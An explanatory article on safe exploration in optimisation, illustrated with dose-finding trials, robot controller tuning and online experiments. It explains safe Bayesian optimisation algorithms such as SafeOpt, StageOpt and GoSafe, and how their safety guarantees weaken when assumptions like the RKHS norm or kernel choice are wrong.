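# Safe exploration when an optimiser's actions are real-world interventions

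## What makes exploration safe when every action is a real intervention?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some errors can do serious damage. It comes up wherever a person or a program has to find a good action by trying actions in the real world, such as setting the dose of a new drug, tuning a machine, or changing software that millions of people use. Ordinary trial-and-error methods try a wide range of actions, including bad ones, which is fine in a board game but unacceptable in a hospital.

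Suppose doctors plan to test a drug at five doses between 10 and 80 mg. Three patients have taken 20 mg without serious trouble, and a fourth is waiting. At 40 mg the drug may work much better, or it may damage the patient's liver. Animal studies have narrowed the range of likely outcomes, but only giving a patient 40 mg will show what it does. Giving 20 mg again is more cautious, but it would reveal little about 40 mg, and if 20 mg is too weak to treat the disease, everyone who takes it goes through a trial without benefit.

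In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce this conflict to a choice between two untried actions, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can't observe anything beforehand that distinguishes them, so no rule for choosing can guarantee a good result. Any method that promises safety therefore needs something besides its own trials: an assumption that mistakes are recoverable, prior knowledge, or someone to ask. The dose example relies mostly on prior knowledge. Doctors expect a slightly higher dose to be slightly more toxic, so they can infer something about 25 mg from results at 20 mg, but rather less about 80 mg.

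### Terms

The learner is whatever chooses the next action based on past outcomes, such as an algorithm, a trial design or an AI agent. An intervention is one action that affects real people or equipment. Here, it is one patient taking one dose. A safety constraint requires some measured quantity to stay on the right side of a limit, called the safety threshold. In *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) write the constraint as s(x) ≥ h, where x is the action, s(x) the safety measure and h the threshold. They distinguish it from a feasibility constraint, such as a design requirement, where a breach makes the solution useless but has no serious consequences.

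A violation is an intervention whose true outcome breaks the safety constraint. The learner often has to infer violations from noisy results, so it can miss one. Suppose no more than 25% of patients at a given dose may suffer a severe side effect. If the true rate at a dose is 40%, three patients in a row will still come through unharmed about one time in five. A patient can also suffer the side effect at a dose where the true rate is only 10%, which is within the limit.

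A safe starting point is an action known to be safe before any data come in. The baseline is current practice, such as the standard treatment, and it matters because the safety threshold may be an absolute number or a comparison with the baseline. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) describes a trial of a blood-pressure drug in which each patient should do as well as they would on the standard drug, within a set tolerance. This comparison is harder to check than an absolute limit because investigators can't observe how a patient who takes the new drug would have done on the old one. They have to estimate that outcome and allow for error in the estimate.

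The observation window is the period after an intervention when people check for harm. If the window is 28 days, an intervention whose only harm is liver damage on day 40 is recorded as harmless.

### Four demands that all go by the name of safety

Sometimes only the final choice has to be safe. In *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014) imagine a food company looking for a low-calorie cookie that at least 95% of tasters like. A bad cookie in the taste test only disappoints a few tasters, so the constraint needs to hold only for the recipe the company settles on. In their chemistry example, some mixtures explode, but the chemists already know which combinations to avoid. They specify these in advance so that the learner doesn't have to discover them by causing explosions.

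A stricter requirement is that every intervention be safe with high probability. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) states the usual form as f(xₜ) ≥ h at every step t, where f is the unknown function the learner is trying to maximise, xₜ is the intervention at step t, and h is the safety threshold. This must hold over the whole run with a probability the user sets in advance.

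Another option is to cap the share of interventions that go wrong. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) guarantees such a cap at any rate the user chooses. In the blood-pressure trial, Avery and colleagues set it at 1% of steps. The cap applies to the run as a whole and doesn't determine which patients make up the 1% or how badly they do.

Alternatively, the requirement may apply to total performance, which must not fall too far below what the baseline would have achieved. An online shop might accept an experiment as long as cumulative revenue never falls more than 2% below what the old site would have earned. A bad day is then acceptable if earlier gains make up for it. This makes sense for money but much less for injuries. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

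Four hypothetical trials of 100 patients each show how much these requirements can differ. In each, the standard drug would have helped 50 patients, and the trial may fall at most 10% short of that. The permitted violation rate is 1%.

| What happened in the trial | Final dose safe? | No violations? | Violations at most 1%? | At least 45 helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three patients got too high a dose; the doctors then found a good one; 60 helped | Yes | No | No | Yes |
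| One patient got too high a dose; 60 helped | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone stayed on the lowest dose; 10 helped | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No dose was too high and 60 were helped, but the doctors then recommended an untried higher dose that proved toxic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Safe with high probability" describes a method over many repetitions, so a single trial can't establish that probability. One run without a safety violation may be luck.

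### How small risks add up

Suppose each intervention carries an independent 1% chance of a violation. The chance of completing 100 interventions without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 500 it is below 1%. A 95% chance of completing 100 without a violation requires a risk per intervention of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the same multiplication in the learner's objective. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, where most learning theory would use the sum.

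The 37% figure assumes that violations are independent, which they often aren't in real cases. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the learner's model of the drug is right and no action causes a violation, and a 1% chance that the model is so wrong that every action does. Each action still carries a 1% risk, but the chance of a run of a hundred actions with no violations is now 99%. Or suppose that exactly one action in every hundred goes wrong, at a random point. The risk per action is again 1%, but every such run contains a violation. All three cases average one violation per hundred actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) makes the general point that being safe often enough on average is necessary for staying safe throughout, but not sufficient.

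*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the safety constraint in that field. One useful inequality in the survey holds whether or not violations are independent: the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. If a designer caps the expected number at 0.05, the chance of any violation is at most 5%. This cap can require unnecessary caution. A run with a 5% chance of 100 violations and otherwise none meets the 5% limit exactly, but its expected number of violations is 5, a hundred times the cap.

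*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends a training method so that it can handle a limit on the probability of failure directly. The method's guarantee weakens with each update to the policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions. If the method starts from a safe policy, all the policies it passes through in K updates stay within a margin of the safety limit with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the failure probability allowed for each update. With δ at 0.1%, that probability is at least 90% after 100 updates, but there is no guarantee after 1,000. A smaller δ strengthens the guarantee but requires more test runs per update. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so cutting δ tenfold takes less than 30% more runs. Those extra runs are easy to do with a simulated robot, but not in a trial limited to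 30 patients.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A company that releases a bad software feature can switch it off, which stops the damage and lets the company try something else. The system recovers, although a user who lost an afternoon's work doesn't get that time back. Stopping the action may not reverse an injury to a patient or repair a wrecked machine.

Irreversible changes aren't always harmful. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) contrasts breaking a glass with stirring cream into coffee. Neither can be undone, but people want the cream mixed in. Safety depends on whether the learner can recover the value it has lost.

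Much of the theory of learning by trial and error has assumed ergodicity, meaning that from any state, some course of action leads to any other state. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that a model helicopter learning to fly breaks this assumption the first time it crashes. The paper proposes replacing the assumption with a safety condition. A way of exploring is safe at level δ if the helicopter, when called home, can get back with probability at least δ.

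Two of Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexamples apply well to medicine. The first shows that a list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because the same action can be part of a safe plan or an unsafe one, depending on how often the learner repeats it. For example, a dose that is harmless once may build up in the body if it is repeated over ten days. In the second, the learner is certain that one of two routes leads back from a state, but doesn't know which. Moldovan and Abbeel count entering that state as unsafe. That seems right, because knowing that one of two antidotes works doesn't make a patient safe if the wrong one kills.

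An action can harm nobody and still end the learning. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) addresses learners that get stuck in a state with no safe action left by requiring that the learner be able to return. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) describes "safe islands", where every available action is harmless but the learner knows no safe route back, so it may stay there for good and do worse than it could elsewhere. In practice, learning more often ends because of a violation. Kim and colleagues model this as a maximum number of failures, often zero, beyond which the algorithm has failed and cannot continue. A violation can also ruin the measurement. If the equipment breaks, the learner finds out that it crossed the limit but not by how much.

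Researchers had wanted learners whose performance is sure to approach the best possible in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such a learner has to keep trying everything. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that it will therefore, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to reach its own destruction, which they call incapacitation. They assume only that no course of action brings near-perfect reward forever. The problem is easy to miss because, under the usual definition of success, a trapped learner counts as optimal once nothing could do better from inside the trap. The theorem concerns unlimited time and a learner that can rule out no environment in advance, so it doesn't apply to doctors with 30 patients and a good knowledge of pharmacology. It does suggest that eventual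 optimality is the wrong goal in a dangerous environment.

### Why simulation and old records are not enough

A natural approach is to do the dangerous exploration in simulation, which can work for robots. Mestres and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and then ran them, without further training, on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. They acknowledge that their practical set-up didn't meet all the assumptions of their theory, so the flights are evidence that the approach works but don't test its theoretical guarantee. Simulation is also easier for robots because engineers can model their mechanics fairly well, whereas nobody can do the same for a liver's response to a molecule that no human has ever taken.

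Past data have a similar limit. Avery and colleagues use records of the standard treatment to predict how each new patient would have done on it, reweighting the records by age if they come from a hospital with younger patients. This makes the baseline much clearer, but the records contain nothing about the new treatment. Plaut and colleagues argue more broadly that a sufficiently general agent will sooner or later meet situations that no laboratory prepared it for. Simulation and records can still supply a safe starting point, rule out plainly bad actions, and leave fewer questions to settle on live subjects.

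### Three fields with the same problem

In safe Bayesian optimisation, a machine learning method, each action is a choice of settings, such as those for a robot's controller or for electrical stimulation of a patient's brain. The outcome is a performance score or the patient's comfort, and the harm is a damaged machine or a hurt patient. Each evaluation is expensive, so the learner may get as few as ten. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm, aims to keep the outcome of every evaluation above a safety threshold.

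In early clinical trials, the action is the dose for the next patient or small group, and the outcome is whether a severe side effect appears within the observation window. The side effect is itself the harm, and it may be fatal. Dose-escalation rules determine when the trial may move to a higher dose. Which constraint to use is an open question in medicine generally. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives treatment-planning examples of a hard cap on each dose and of a limit on the probability of death, and a treatment plan could satisfy either one while violating the other.

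In online experiments, the third case, a company shows some users a changed version of its website or app and measures what they do and how the software behaves. The change may cause crashes, reduce sales or drive users away for good. Companies watch guardrail metrics, which the experiment must not worsen, and release the change to more users in stages. Most harmful changes do little damage and can be switched off quickly, but a single one can reach more people in an hour than an early drug trial treats in total.

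## How does safe Bayesian optimisation choose its next action?

Bayesian optimisation finds good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or money. For example, a robot's controller may have four adjustable numbers, and the only sure way to learn how well a combination works is to run the robot with it. After each trial, the learner updates a statistical model of how the outcome depends on the settings, then uses the model to choose what to try next. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to at least 1964. Google's optimisation service, Vizier, relies on Bayesian optimisation and has handled more than 70 million problems.

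Ordinary Bayesian optimisation will try any setting that looks promising or informative. The safe version uses the same kind of model, but first identifies the settings it can certify as safe and chooses only among those.

### Predicting the outcome of an untried action

The model is usually a Gaussian process. For every action, tried or not, it gives a predicted outcome (the mean) and a standard deviation for the prediction's uncertainty. Its main component is the kernel, a function k(x, x′) that sets how similar the outcomes of actions x and x′ should be. Most kernels have a high value for nearby actions and a value near zero for distant ones.

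Suppose the learner has tried some actions and measured the outcomes y, and the measurement noise has variance λ. If the model starts from a prediction of zero everywhere, its mean and variance at an action x are:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of tried actions, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each tried action, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past results. The variance starts at k(x, x) and shrinks as trials accumulate near x. It depends on which actions were tried, but not on their results.

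The learner then draws a band around the mean, μ(x) ± βσ(x). A larger β makes the learner more cautious by widening the band, which makes the band more likely to contain the true outcome but leaves fewer actions that the learner can certify as safe.

For example, take a single trial at x = 2 that returned 2.31, with λ = 0.1 and the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/4.5). With β = 2 the model predicts:

| Action | Mean | Standard deviation | Band |
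|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.30 | 1.50 to 2.70 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 0.65 | 0.39 to 2.97 |
| 3.5 | 1.27 | 0.82 | −0.36 to 2.91 |
| 6.5 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 to 2.02 |

At 6.5 the model's prediction is almost back to 0 ± 2, the band every action had before the first trial. If the safety threshold is 0, the model alone can't certify any action with that band as safe, so the learner needs a safe starting point from somewhere else. In robotics this is often a mediocre setting taken from a simulation or an engineer's experience.

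### Constrained and safe are different problems

Many optimisation problems have a constraint. An engineer tuning a controller to save energy also has to cap its tracking error, because otherwise the best solution is a controller that does nothing. In constrained Bayesian optimisation, only the final setting has to meet the constraint, as in Gelbart and colleagues' low-calorie cookie example.

A common rule multiplies an action's expected improvement by the probability that the action meets the constraint. An action with an expected improvement of 10 and a 30% chance of meeting the constraint scores 3, while one with an expected improvement of 2 and a 99% chance scores 1.98. The learner tries the first action, even though it estimates a 70% chance of a violation. This is sensible in a taste test or an A/B test of two versions of a web page, but not if a violation would break a robot.

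Safe Bayesian optimisation applies the constraint to every trial. It would discard the first action however large the possible gain.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, tried to make a constrained learner safe on simulated functions by requiring a very high probability of safety at each step. They allowed a 10% chance of any violation over the whole run and divided it equally among the steps, which for 100 steps leaves 0.1% each. This made the learner so cautious that it failed to find the best action, while two safe methods found it. The safe methods don't have to divide up the risk, because their theory requires bands that contain the true outcome at every action and every step together, with one overall probability of failure.

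### SafeOpt, step by step

Most later work in the field builds on the SafeOpt algorithm. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed it for problems where one number, such as a patient's response to a treatment, measures both performance and safety.

To continue the example, let the available actions be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 12. The threshold is 0 and the safe starting point is x = 2. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz bound L, an upper limit on how fast the outcome can change as the action changes. Let L = 1, so changing the action by one unit can change the outcome by at most 1.

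After the trial at 2, SafeOpt computes the bands in the table. It intersects each new band with all the earlier ones for the same action, so the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises. An action that has entered the safe set therefore never leaves it. This is harmless if the bands are right, but if an action entered because of a wrong band, later evidence won't remove it.

Next comes the enlargement of the safe set. SafeOpt certifies an action x′ if some action x already in the safe set satisfies

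ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where ℓ(x) is the lower bound at x, d is the distance between the two actions and h is the threshold. At x = 2 the lower bound is 1.5. The outcome can't fall by more than 1 per unit, so it takes at least 1.5 units to reach 0, and SafeOpt certifies everything from 0.5 to 3.5. The action 3.5 qualifies even though its own band dips to −0.36, because the Lipschitz bound rules out the lower part of that band.

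SafeOpt then picks out two kinds of action within the safe set. Possible maximisers are actions that could still be the best, meaning that their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. Since the lower bound at x = 2 is 1.5, an action with an upper bound of 1.2 would not qualify. Possible expanders are actions that could enlarge the safe set if their outcome equalled their upper bound. At x = 3.5 the upper bound is 2.91, and an outcome that high would let the learner certify actions up to x = 6.4, so 3.5 is a possible expander.

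SafeOpt tries whichever of these candidates has the widest band. In the example, the two ends, 0.5 and 3.5, are tied. Say it tries 3.5 and measures about 1.4. The band there narrows to between 0.8 and 2.0, and the new lower bound of 0.8 extends the safe set by 0.8, to 4.3. The widest band is now at 0.5, so SafeOpt tries that next.

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt, which chooses the most uncertain action, with a simpler learner that always took the most promising certified action, the one with the highest upper bound. They ran both for 100 trials on each of 100 random functions, from 100 different safe starting points per function. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best outcome that a safe learner could reach. The simpler learner sometimes ignored unpromising actions at the edge of its safe set, so it never explored the actions beyond them.

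### What SafeOpt guarantees

The theorem gives two guarantees that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks δ. First, every action SafeOpt tries is safe. Second, after enough trials, the action it recommends (the one with the highest lower bound) has an outcome within ε of the best SafeOpt could have reached safely.

This requires a safe starting point, a correct Lipschitz bound, bounded measurement noise and a large enough β. The formula for β uses an upper limit on the outcome function's RKHS norm, which measures how complex the function is relative to the chosen kernel. All of these must be known in advance.

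"Enough trials" means the smallest number t that satisfies

t / (βₜγₜ) ≥ C(|R| + 1) / ε²

where |R| is the number of safely reachable actions, γₜ is the most that t trials could reveal about the function, and C is a constant that depends on the noise. Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times as large. Because β and γ also grow with t, the number of trials has to rise by at least a factor of four. Precision is expensive, and so is a large safe region. The safety promise doesn't wait for any of this, since it covers the first trial as well as the last.

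The experiments in the 2015 paper support the theorem, but in favourable conditions, since the random functions came from the same Gaussian process that SafeOpt used as its model. The paper also tested the algorithm on film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For one user, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser's fourth suggestion fell below the threshold, while SafeOpt's first four all passed. Over many users, SafeOpt still made unsafe recommendations, though very rarely.

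The third test used recordings of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to those recordings and let the algorithms choose among the recorded electrode configurations. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set safely. But an algorithm starting on a new patient has no such recordings to estimate how smooth the response is.

### The better region beyond the gap

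Suppose in the running example the true outcome falls to 0 at x = 5, stays below 0 until x = 6, and then climbs to 3.5 at x = 10. Below x = 5, the best outcome is 2.1, near x = 2. SafeOpt will end up there, with 60% of the 3.5 available at x = 10.

More trials will not change this. To certify an action beyond the gap, the learner would need a safe action x on the near side whose outcome is large enough to cover the distance. But the outcome is 0 at x = 5 and can change by at most 1 per unit, so at any x to the left it is at most 5 − x. A trial at x can therefore certify actions only up to x + (5 − x) = 5, so the learner cannot cross the gap, however narrow it is. Measurement error can stop the learner even earlier. If the outcome stays positive but comes very close to 0, the learner may never be certain enough to pass.

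Sui and colleagues prove that, given SafeOpt's starting point and Lipschitz bound and measurements accurate only to within ε, no algorithm can certify an action outside the reachable set. Their guarantee therefore compares SafeOpt with the best reachable outcome, not the best outcome overall, so the claim that it "converges to the optimum" is misleading without that qualification.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that even simple linear control systems can have separate regions of safe settings. With several adjustable parameters, the learner may find a way around an unsafe patch, so unsafe settings keep it from a safe region only when they cut that region off completely.

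The loss is also hard to notice, because the data look the same whether or not a better option lies on the other side of the unsafe region. If the outcome is pain relief, the patient keeps a treatment that works moderately well, and nobody has any particular reason to suspect that another would have worked much better. A second safe starting point on the far side would solve the problem if someone knew of one.

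### Measuring safety separately from performance

SafeOpt uses a single number as both goal and constraint, which works for patient comfort but is often wrong for machines. A controller that reacts very strongly may follow its target closely on average and still overshoot badly enough to hit something. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore extends the algorithm to handle several constraints that are independent of performance. This version, SafeOpt-MC, models performance and each safety measure as separate functions, and adds an action to the safe set only if it meets every safety constraint. For a robot among obstacles, one safety measure could be its smallest distance to an obstacle during the run.

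The rule of choosing the widest band is a problem when outcomes are measured on different scales. Suppose the learner measures a patient's grip from 0 to 100 and discomfort from 0 to 1. The band for grip will nearly always be wider because its units are smaller, so the learner will neglect trials that would reduce its uncertainty about discomfort.

StageOpt, the algorithm in Sui and colleagues' 2018 paper, avoids the comparison by doing the two jobs one after the other. In the first stage it considers only safety and tries the most uncertain possible expander until the bands at the edge of the safe set are narrow enough. In the second it considers only performance and tries the certified action with the highest upper bound, μ(x) + βσ(x). In simulations where the safety measures varied a tenth as much as performance, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good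 action sooner.

The separation also lets the two measurements come from different procedures. In the first stage, doctors could ask a patient only whether a stimulation is comfortable. In the second, they could ask which of two stimulations works better, a comparison that many people find easier than giving a score.

The first stage maps the whole safe region without considering benefit, so it includes parts where the treatment does nothing. Those trials take up time on a machine, but in medicine a patient has to undergo them.

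Sui and colleagues also describe a shortcut for when the Lipschitz bound is hard to estimate. The learner drops the bound and certifies an action only if the action's own band lies above the threshold, so safety depends entirely on the Gaussian process. After the first trial in the running example, the learner would certify roughly 0.8 to 3.2 instead of 0.5 to 3.5. With a kernel that assumes a smoother function, it would certify more actions this way than with the Lipschitz bound.

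### GoSafe: trying an uncertified action with a backup ready

SafeOpt treats a trial as unstoppable once it has begun. For robots this is often too pessimistic. A pole takes a moment to fall under a bad controller, so if sensors show it leaning too far, a good controller can take over and catch it. GoSafe uses such takeovers to cross the gap between separate regions of safe controllers.

The algorithm's safe set contains pairs of a controller setting and a robot state (such as the angles of its joints) from which that setting is known to be safe. In the first of its three stages, the algorithm runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state. In the second, it explores settings and starting states together, trying only pairs it can certify as safe, and records which setting can rescue the robot from which state.

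In the third stage, which is new, GoSafe tries a setting that it can't certify, starting from a state for which it has a backup, and monitors the robot throughout. If the robot nears the edge of the set of states with a known backup, the backup takes over and the trial ends. If the run finishes uninterrupted, the setting joins the safe set, however far it is from any certified before. The algorithm then returns to the first two stages to explore the new region. It may retry an interrupted setting later, because an interruption doesn't prove that the setting would have failed.

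Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe is safe with the same high probability as SafeOpt. It also finds the best setting overall, if that setting keeps the robot within the rescuable states throughout the run. If the best controller takes the robot through states from which no rescue is known, the backup will interrupt it every time.

GoSafe was tested on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a horizontal arm that rotates to keep the pole upright. It tuned two numbers in the controller, spending 20 trials on the first stage and 100 on the second before searching for new safe regions. The backup cut short most of the trials in that search. GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than any in the first, and the pole did not drop in any run.

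For comparison, Baumann and colleagues ran a constrained Bayesian optimiser on the same pendulum. In two runs it found a controller about as good as GoSafe's after 28 and 18 trials, but it failed 10 and 7 times while exploring. Those failures did little harm on a laboratory pendulum, so the constrained method looks like the better choice there. On a more fragile robot, GoSafe's hundred extra trials may cost less than a single repair.

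GoSafe therefore needs more than SafeOpt does. The process has to unfold over time, sensors have to follow it closely, and the backup must act before the harm is done. An infusion that a nurse can stop comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a tablet doesn't, because a patient who has swallowed 40 mg can't switch to 20 mg halfway through.

### Uses on patients and machines

The StageOpt paper reports the most detailed published human test relevant to these algorithms. The goal was to restore some ability to grip in a tetraplegic patient by stimulating the spinal cord through a 32-electrode implant. A bad pattern of stimulation can be painful and set back rehabilitation. The team ran 564 trials over 10 weeks. StageOpt chose the pattern of active electrodes, and the team exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for each pattern.

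StageOpt never tried an unsafe pattern. The doctors were confident that it had mapped the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns clearly beat the best one the physician had found.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one patient. Even if the trials had been independent, 564 without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.5%. The improvement is harder to interpret. The algorithm assumes that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge, but a person who practises gripping for 10 weeks may well get better at it. Some of the late gains could reflect the patient's recovery, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much. The algorithm also took most of the 10 weeks to overtake the physician.

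Robotics researchers first used safe Bayesian optimisation on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors that crash easily if their controllers are badly tuned. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) used performance itself as the safety measure. Their 2016 study set safety constraints separate from performance and tuned both linear and nonlinear control laws in flight. It also added flying speed to the model as a "context", a condition that affects the outcome but isn't being tuned, so that results at one speed help to certify settings as safe at another. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that the method tuned the controllers safely.

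Other teams have applied safe methods to walking robots, racing cars and a free-electron laser, which uses a particle accelerator to produce intense pulses of light. Fiedler and colleagues also mention automated deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes stimulate tissue inside the skull. But Stenger and colleagues cite a racing-car study that reported safety violations caused by badly chosen Gaussian process settings.

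Safe methods are still a minority choice. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers on real hardware. Only 16 used safe exploration, while 57 used the basic method without any extension. Many of the 110 involved laboratory demonstrators, where engineers can reasonably accept a few failures because each is only a nuisance.

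Safe methods are also hard to use with many parameters. The vast majority of the hardware studies tuned fewer than ten, and SafeOpt becomes hard to use well below that number because it searches a finite list of actions. With 20 values for each of six parameters, the list has 64 million entries. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most existing methods for relying on such a list and on an extra quantity, like the Lipschitz bound, that the user must set correctly. It proposes using the Gaussian process itself to identify the most informative safe action, which also works when parameters vary continuously.

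Few practitioners calculate β from the theorem. The formulas tend to give bands so wide that the learner can barely explore, so most studies fix β at 2 or 3, as in the example above. They usually fix the kernel's settings in advance too. According to Stenger and colleagues, such shortcuts often invalidate the theoretical guarantee, although the learner may still be cautious enough to be useful.

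## What do the guarantees of safe Bayesian optimisation assume, and what if they are wrong?

SafeOpt's safety theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every trial is safe, provided a list of assumptions holds. If any of them is false, the theorem no longer applies, and the learner is safe only by luck or because its designers left a large margin. A false assumption usually goes undetected until an unsafe trial exposes it.

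| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| A known safety threshold | The learner keeps outcomes above the wrong limit |
| A safe starting point | The first trial may already be a violation |
| A suitable kernel | The model expects gentle changes where the true outcome swings or jumps |
| An upper limit on the RKHS norm | The band may be too narrow to contain the true outcome |
| A correct noise model | One flattering measurement can certify a dangerous action |
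| A large enough Lipschitz bound (in some versions) | The learner extends the safe set too far |

People who know the application choose the safety threshold and the starting point. An engineer, for example, can say how far a car may drift from its path and can usually name a cautious setting that keeps it within that limit. If the starting point is unsafe, it stays in the safe set permanently, because SafeOpt never removes an action from that set.

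The kernel, the norm and the noise model are harder to supply. They all affect β, and so the width of the band.

### Where the unknown norm enters

Most analyses of SafeOpt use a formula for β that Fiedler and colleagues quote from a 2017 result by Chowdhury and Gopalan:

βₜ = ‖f‖ₖ + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

Here ‖f‖ₖ is the RKHS norm of the true outcome function f under the kernel k. R limits the noise. Roughly, extreme measurement errors must be no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The term γₜ₋₁ is the most information t − 1 trials could provide about the function, and δ is the user's limit on the probability that the band fails at any action or step.

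The square-root term in β accounts for noise. The norm accounts for what the learner hasn't tried, since a function with a large norm can change a lot between two tried actions even when measurements are perfect. If R is 0.1, γ is 10 and δ is 0.01, the noise term is 0.56, so β is 10.6 when the norm is 10 and 3.1 when the norm is 2.5. In both cases, most of β comes from the norm, which is a property of the unknown function the learner is trying to discover.

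A function made of kernel-shaped bumps, f(x) = Σ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), has the squared norm ΣΣ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). With the bell-shaped kernel from the earlier example, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3. The same function can have a very different norm under another kernel. For example, a bell-shaped bump of height 1 has norm 1 if the kernel is exactly as wide as the bump, and norm 1.9 if the kernel is 1.4 times as wide. If the kernel is 1.5 times as wide, the norm is infinite and no β is large enough. A wrong kernel width can thus break both the kernel assumption and the norm assumption.

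Formulas for the norm tend to require knowing the whole function. Calculations from a finite number of points generally give a lower limit on the norm, but safety requires an upper one. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers can't at present derive a reliable upper limit from the knowledge they normally have. For example, an engineer may know that a small change in a steering parameter moves the car by a few centimetres at most, but nobody has a method for turning that into an upper limit on the norm.

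The other awkward term, γ, is easier to avoid. A newer formula replaces it with a quantity computed from the actions tried so far. Fiedler and colleagues used this formula in SafeOpt and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. It keeps the theoretical guarantee, provided someone supplies the norm.

### What happens when β is fixed at 2

Since the norm is unknown, users of SafeOpt pick a constant for β. Fiedler and colleagues tested the popular choice of 2 in two experiments.

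The first experiment tested only the band, with no learner choosing actions. The team generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, all with norm 10. For each function, they created 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked whether the whole function lay inside the band. On average, 2,727 of each function's 10,000 data sets failed this check.

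The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the largest value possible with that average (about 4,450, if every function failed either always or never). So the band was probably reliable for many of the functions and very unreliable for others. The likely reason is that all the measurements came from between 0 and 1, and far from any measurement the band is close to 0 ± 2. A function that rises well above 2 there goes outside the band whatever the measurements were. A function with a norm of 10 can easily do that, and the formula would have put β above 10.

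A function can leave the confidence band without causing an unsafe trial, because it may do so where the learner never samples. The second experiment therefore ran SafeOpt itself on one function. The team set the threshold slightly below the function's average, so that part of the range was unsafe, and supplied a Lipschitz bound 10% above the steepest slope they could find. Of 10,000 runs from random safe starting points, 2,862 made at least one unsafe query.

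That function was the worst of 100. Over all of them, about 4% of runs included a violation. A wider comparison on the same functions also shows what happens when the user supplies a norm and gets it wrong. The true norm is 10, and in the last three rows the user has asked for a failure probability of at most 1%:

| Setting | Runs that couldn't start exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
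|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Norm set to 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Final performance measures how far the recommended action gets from the threshold (0%) to the best outcome anywhere (100%).

The row for 2.5 is worrying because the average violation rate of 0.9% is within the user's 1% limit, but the rate on the worst function was 13 times that limit. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. A company that tested its method on a hundred machines and looked only at the average would miss the problem.

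Choosing a very high norm to be safe can prevent the optimiser from exploring at all, as happened in two thirds of the runs at twice the true value. It's also unclear what "very high" would mean for a quantity that nobody can estimate.

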